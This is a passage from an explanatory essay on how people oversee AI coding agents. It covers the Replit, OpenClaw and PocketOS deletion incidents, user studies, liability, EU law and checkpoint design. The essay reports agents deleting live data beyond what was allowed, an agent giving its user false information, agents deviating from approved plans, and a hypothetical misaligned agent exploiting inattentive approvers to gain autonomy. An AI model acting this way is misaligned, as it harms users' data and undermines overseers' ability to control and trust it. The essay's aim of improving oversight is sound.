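| Replit, July 2025 | Agent able to change the live database, with a freeze stated only in conversation | Yes, but Replit had no planning-only mode at the time | A separate live database |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | A request in conversation, with no approval setting reported | Yes, if the software had held each deletion until Yue approved it | Access that let the agent read email but not delete it |
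| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written safety rules, with Cursor's approval mode not reported | Perhaps, if someone had read the command and refused it | A token that couldn't delete anything, or a delay before deletion |

In the PocketOS case, an approval prompt would have shown a web request containing a long ID and the word "volumeDelete". A careful user might well have refused it, since nobody had asked for a deletion. But she couldn't have told from the ID whether the volume was live, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

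Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Even a token limited to PocketOS's live project might not have saved the database, because if it still allowed every operation within that project, the agent could have sent the same request.

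Both companies then limited what an agent can destroy, which protects even users who never read a prompt. Railway now waits 48 hours before completing a deletion requested by software, as it already did for deletions made through its website. Replit gave apps separate databases for testing and live use. As of July 2026, according to Replit's documentation, the agent can view live data for most apps only through a read-only copy.

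Replit also announced a planning-only mode, which would have let Lemkin keep talking to the agent during the freeze without risking his data. The mode protects a project only while the user stays in it, and SaaStr doubted that it amounted to a real freeze.

### Losing track of one's own code

Sometimes an agent does a task correctly but leaves the user less prepared for the next one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web version of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves, as they might in a strict version of Ask mode.

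Everyone then answered up to twelve questions about their own code without looking at all of it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The researchers hadn't mentioned either test beforehand.

The agent group built the first game faster and met more of its requirements, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large difference. The agent group did only slightly better at adding features, and the chatbot group did better once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first version. Using the agent apparently gave students a better first version but left them less able to build on it.

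Using an agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web development built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, novices did as well as experts but still understood less of the result. An employer who looked only at finished work could put someone who couldn't repair a system in charge of it.

Reviewing more carefully seemed to help, though the groups were tiny. The six agent users who accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62% on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%. The second group also started with more web knowledge, and still scored below the chatbot group's average. One student rarely reviewed the code despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". The students preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less with it.

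The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A newer model would probably build a better game, but it seems unlikely to teach students more about their code. A bigger concern is that the students were doing a practice task for course credit and may have had no reason to care how the game worked. The programmer would care how her shop's code worked, though she might stop caring after merging fifty pull requests that passed all the tests.

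### What older research says about taking over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. But people lose skills they don't practise, and someone who has only been watching may not know enough about the current state of the process to step in. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before despite having less practice.

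Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens. If a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Experiments have since supported much of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and people's workload fell. When the automation failed, however, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These declines were greatest when systems went from analysing information to choosing what to do, two of the four functions that Parasuraman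 and colleagues had separated in 2000.

A coding agent that chooses and carries out its own steps is well past that point, while Ask mode mostly stays on the safer side. The students' results follow the same pattern. Their routine work was better, but they showed weaker understanding when the agent was no longer there.

Other parts of the research apply less well to coding agents. The operators in those experiments had to respond to a failing system as it ran, whereas the programmer can often stop, read the code, restore yesterday's version and ask a second agent what went wrong. An agent could help her recover better than she would alone, which the automated aids in the older studies rarely did. But the agent has to answer correctly, and Lemkin's gave him false information when he most needed help.

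Coding failures also tend to stay hidden longer. A plant operator may hear an alarm within seconds, while a fault in the shop's invoices could go unnoticed until the end of the tax year, when nobody remembers the change. As agents improve, the programmer will get even less practice at finding such faults. The research gives good reason to expect that people who only supervise will recover less well from failures, but it doesn't establish how much less. No experiment on coding agents has yet measured how well people recover from a serious failure in their own long-running project.

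### Contracts, defaults and employers

An agent can't pay compensation, so a person or a company has to. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website's chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. PocketOS was probably similarly answerable to the rental firms, which hadn't chosen Cursor or Railway. Whether a business can recover its losses from an agent's vendor depends largely on the contract.

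Vendors write those contracts, usually in their own favour. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe offered the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for it in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however much data she had lost. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and large customers can negotiate better ones.

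Anthropic advises users to bypass permission checks only on isolated machines. This warning helps a user decide what to do, and it would also help the company argue later that the user knew the risk.

That argument is weaker when the vendor chose the setting. A user who turned off Claude Code's prompts in 2025 had plainly made a decision. Since the defaults changed in 2026, a user who changes nothing relies on a reviewing model that the vendor selected, tested and recommended. If that model allows a disastrous deletion, it is harder to say that she accepted the risk, even if the contract assigns it to her.

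At work, an administrator may have made the choice for her. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a company's agents from 1 to 3 on twelve points, including how much the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single score of 3 puts an agent in the highest tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation. An agent that could permanently delete the shop's database would be in that tier even if it asked for approval before every step. An employee who keeps to the settings her company approved has a good case that the company accepted the risk.

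The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study set similar limits without a formal framework. Agents wrote and reviewed the code, but she gave them no access to patients' live data and approved each release herself. This kept her in charge of the decisions with the worst possible consequences without having to understand every line of code.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

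These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

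An ordinary coding agent is in neither group. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* goes a little far in arguing that the Act fails to consider agents because it came before they were common. The main problem is that the Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Article 14 would generally cover a simple program that the programmer used to rank job applicants for her shop, but not the agent that can delete her customers' orders.

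Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not change people's behavior much, since knowing about incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful in Wu and colleagues' survey. A company could train its staff about the bias, document the training and see no change in what they approve.

A second European law may matter more to private users. The new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including destroyed data, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It might help someone whose agent deleted her family photos because of a defect, but not a shop that lost its order database.

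### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy level. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or send the developer back to revise the agent or the case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

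Certification could make responsibility clearer. If an agent certified to consult its user acted without doing so, the developer would have to explain why. If a user had added a powerful tool that the certificate didn't cover, she might bear more of the responsibility. This is an inference from the proposal, which doesn't set out rules on liability.

Certifying agents is difficult because their surroundings change all the time. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster way to renew certificates for minor updates, but Cursor's developers couldn't have known that a PocketOS file contained a token with access to everything. A certificate would be more practical for an agent with a fixed set of tools, such as one that handles refunds for a single shop, than for a coding agent that can run almost any command on its user's computer.

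A certificate for the approver level would also show only that the agent asks for approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They also leave open how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, from exploiting an inattentive approver to gain more freedom.

### Should users answer for the level they chose?

One can reasonably argue that users should be held responsible, because they benefit from the faster work, they know things about their data that no vendor can know, and some switch off protections after reading a plain warning. Lemkin could have looked up how rollback worked, and Crane's company could have kept a recent backup somewhere else. If vendors always paid, users would have less reason to take such precautions, and careful customers would share the cost through higher prices.

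The opposing view is that blaming the user often means blaming the person with the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name, because the person absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Vendors see how people behave across millions of sessions and know that attention fades. They can also often prevent the damage more easily than users can. Railway's 48-hour delay protects all its customers. Without it, each customer would have had to work out what an old token could do.

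The second view seems stronger when a user relied on a protection that didn't work, or couldn't have seen how much access she was giving. SaaStr accepted some blame for not knowing that testing and live use shared a database, but few customers would think to ask. The first view is stronger when the user understood the danger and had a safe alternative. If the programmer turns off every prompt, gives the agent her own login to the live shop and ignores an offer to work on a copy, she has chosen the risk. She would still be answerable to her customers, even if she had a good claim against the vendor, because they didn't choose it.

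## How can people oversee an agent without approving every step?

The programmer has to answer to her customers for whatever an agent does to her shop, but approving every command is a poor way to control the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and describes four other kinds of oversight. Developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the group mostly delegated small tasks, so the interviews are better evidence of how these practices work than of how common they are.

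Developers set limits through the agent's settings or a file of standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode. A limit that software enforces, such as a sandbox or a deny rule, works even when nobody is watching the agent. But someone has to foresee the danger to set the right limit, and few people would think to protect, for example, a courier's list.

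### Approving a plan

A programmer who reviews a plan can change the agent's course by editing a line of text. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people take them more seriously than single commands. But *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners and found that six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked straight through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable if they do inspect it. One of the five spent under five minutes on a plan, then read the resulting code line by line.

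Plans also leave things out. One interviewee's agent proposed something impossible because it missed a network restriction buried in another team's documentation. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head", and the courier's date format might be one of them.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make a coding agent's plans easier to question. It shows the agent's assumptions and lets the developer challenge them, edit a stage of the work or add a condition the result must meet. The agent then revises the plan. Sixteen developers tried both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they focused more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control, but took longer.

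Felder and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that agents often deviate from the plans they are given, so even a carefully revised plan isn't a reliable record of what the agent did. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed still checked the plan instead of the code.

The quality of the plan matters too. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The agent solved more problems when it had a standard plan, and more still when it was reminded of the plan along the way, but it did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

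People can't always tell a good plan from a bad one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Their involvement fixed some faulty plans and made others worse. It didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. Today's models are much stronger, but their wrong plans may also be more convincing.

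### Checking in partway through

At a check-in, the user sees what the agent has done so far and says whether it is right. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of these check-ins as a mathematical problem. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole history for a mistake and wait while the agent redoes most of the job, but checking every step can take as much effort as doing the work herself.

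Suppose she last verified step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time for the rest of the job is then:

T(i, j) = C + P × R(j) + Σ P(m) × [D(m) + F + A(m) + R(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since *i* was right. The sum covers each step *m* that could have been the first to go wrong, and P(m) is the chance that it was. If step *m* was the first wrong one, she spends D(m) finding the mistake and F explaining how to fix it, and the agent spends A(m) redoing the work from there. R is the shortest expected time for the remaining work. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total.

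In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each of the others 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2 and 3, then wait until step 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or about 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. For the date job, the programmer would benefit from checking the first finished page before the agent changes the other eleven files.

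The experiment was favourable to checkpoints in some ways. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a planted mistake, which gave people a reason to look closely. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone checks a faulty step and misses the fault. It measures only time, so an email to the wrong customer counts as no worse than a slow web page. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

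### Hedwig: learning when to ask

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) tried to infer from a developer's own decisions when an agent should check in. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

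Hedwig, a coding agent presented in May 2026, sorts a developer's instructions into two kinds. Its software enforces strict limits, such as never writing to a certain folder. It adds softer advice, such as reusing existing code, to the model's prompt when relevant.

For other actions, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but were listed for later review, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer's approval. Each answer adjusts the model, so a few refusals lead to more questions about similar changes and a few approvals lead to fewer. The developer can also withdraw trust from one part of a project without losing the rest of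 what Hedwig has learned.

The researchers tested Hedwig without real users. They invented 20 decisions by a cautious developer and 20 by a permissive one, and trained a separate copy of Hedwig on each set. Each copy then did two small jobs involving 11 changes in total. Another AI model judged which changes the developer would have wanted to see first. For comparison, Claude Code did the same jobs with each developer's preferences written in its instructions.

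| Simulated developer | Changes that needed a check-in | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig prompted too often, and Claude Code did not show half of what the cautious developer wanted to see. But this was a single run, Hedwig started with a history that Claude Code lacked, and the count excluded Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The comparison shows that the method can work but does not establish that it would make people safer.

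A larger problem is that frequent approvals may not mean a developer wants less oversight. In the evaluation, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins if she had approved at least 90% of past actions. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts in August, so the average user would meet that threshold whether or not she had read them. Salerno and colleagues warn against mistaking fatigue for preference in this way. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help. It doesn't yet consider whether a change can be undone, which seems a better basis for skipping a question than a string of quick approvals.

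### Watching the agent work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they act. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely supervised agents this way. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Two found it inefficient to correct an agent midway, and one of them would instead stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

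Watching an agent also does little to stop a mistake as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, and it takes up the time that delegating was meant to free. One of Zhou's participants said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

A better display of an agent's work may not help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that lists what a task requires and what the agent has assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this display than with the usual log of steps, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were with the log.

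### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing the result takes less of a programmer's time than watching the agent work, but the programmer has to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden fault. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

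Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did checks beyond running the required tests, but often these checks couldn't have revealed the fault. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would show this, because the balance should be zero, but running the supplied example again wouldn't. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it.

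People's success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, mainly because they chose better checks and understood the results. Seeing a failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last group included only six people, so the evidence for the drop is tentative. If the drop is real, users of a more reliable agent will see fewer failures that remind them to be careful.

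These exercises were small and used planted faults, and the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task. But Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about shortcuts in professional work, some of which would let the same kind of fault through. Developers treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. Even a careful reviewer has to recheck everything after asking for a correction, because the agent may have changed something else.

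### Making mistakes cheap to undo

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. One answered that autonomy should be "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those words to sort 175 answers. About 66% asked for agents that did the work reliably, 35% for agents they could observe, 34% for firm bounds and 19% for ways to undo or contain mistakes. At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of answers. Reversibility was mentioned least, although it lets developers recover from mistakes that everyone missed.

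*Version control* stores successive versions of a project's files. If the programmer saves a version before the agent starts and has the agent work on a separate branch, she can discard everything it did to those files. But version control doesn't undo the agent's changes to a database or recall an email it sent.

A *snapshot* is a copy of a database or a whole machine at one moment. Suppose a user takes one at 9:00, the agent corrupts her past orders at 9:05, and she notices at noon. If 40 customers have ordered since 9:00, restoring the snapshot will erase their orders unless she has another record of them. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more new data she may lose by restoring the snapshot.

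With *separate test data*, the agent works on a copy, so there is nothing to undo in the live shop. But the copy has to be realistic. If it contains only recent orders, she won't discover that the new code fails on older ones. Using real customers' details in the copy also creates another place they can leak from.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent takes irreversible actions. A tool could at least tell the user which actions are irreversible. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone, which would help a programmer who doesn't know how long her hosting company keeps deleted data.

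People can also become careless when they know they can undo an agent's work, as did the practitioners who accepted plans they only half understood. This carelessness does little harm if they find the fault while it is still easy to undo.

### Two questions for choosing a level

The programmer can choose a level of autonomy based on how easily she can check and undo the result. No experiment has tested this rule, but it draws her attention to where the other methods fail.

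| | Cheap to undo | Costly or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Let the agent finish, then check the result | Let the agent prepare everything, then check it and approve the final step |
| **Hard to check** | Approve a plan and check in early, working in small pieces | Use the agent for advice and drafts until there is a better way to check or undo the work |

**Writing tests** is easy to undo, because she can throw the tests away. Checking them is harder than it looks, since a test can pass without testing anything useful. She can let the agent finish, then put a known fault back into the code and see whether the new tests fail. She should also check that the agent changed only the test files.

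**A redesigned page** is easy to check by looking at it and easy to undo until the shop owner publishes it, so the agent can work alone and even produce three versions for her to choose from. Before publishing, she should place a test order on a phone, because a page that looks good can still have a broken payment button, and she would lose sales until she restored the old page.

**Changing a database** requires less approval on a copy than on the live database. On a copy, the agent can rewrite every order date, fail and try again without asking its user. She can then check that the number of orders hasn't changed, and have a program convert each new date back and compare it with the original. On the live database, she should pause new orders, take a snapshot and personally approve one run of the script that worked on the copy.

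Sending an email can't be undone. Suppose an agent drafts emails to 5,000 customers about late parcels, and 1% of them contain the wrong order. If a reviewer reads 20 at random, there is about an 82% chance that she sees no mistakes. If she then approves the whole batch, 50 customers will get the wrong message. It would be better to have a program check every name and order number against the database, and then for the reviewer, rather than the agent, to send the emails, starting with a small batch.

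A user can make some tasks safer by making them easier to undo or check. For example, a copy of the database makes a change easy to undo, and an automatic comparison makes thousands of emails easier to check. This often helps more than choosing a lower level of autonomy and relying on close attention.

The rule fails when the damage is unrelated to the result she plans to check. An agent that writes tests might copy 200 real customer records into a test file to make it realistic, then push the file to a public project. The task seemed safe on both questions, and the tests may be excellent. Deleting the file won't remove copies that strangers have already made. Only a limit set beforehand, such as blocking the agent's access to customer data and passwords, would have helped. She therefore has to consider what else the agent could do with its access, as well as the task she gave it.

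She can also answer the questions wrongly. In Dissanayake's study, most people who missed a hidden fault were confident in their work, so they would probably have called it easy to check. A change that is easy to undo now may also become hard to undo once other code depends on it.

### When one person supervises many agents

Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At 500 lines an hour, reviewing 15,000 lines would take 30 hours. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

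The number of agents can matter more than how autonomous each one is. Suppose a programmer runs five agents, each of which finishes one pull request an hour, and each request takes her 20 minutes to review. The agents create 100 minutes of reviewing every hour. Even if she does nothing else, she falls 40 minutes further behind each hour, and after six hours she has four hours of reviewing left to do. With three agents, she could just keep up if none of the changes needed a second review.

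Switching between agents also makes it easier to lose track. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The study had no comparison group doing one task at a time, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to multitasking. But 58% of Wu's respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

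Having a second agent review the work can reduce how much a person has to read. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about giving the same request to two agents and being more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement helps rule out random mistakes, but it is weak evidence when both agents lack the same information. For example, neither would know the courier's format if nobody had written it down.

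The programmer could instead read every change that touches payments, customer data or access rights, and rely on tests and a reviewing model for changes that are easy to reverse. She could also limit how many unreviewed pull requests may wait at once, so that agents start no new work when the queue is full. Some agents would then sit idle, but a longer queue would help the shop only if she were willing to merge code that nobody had checked.
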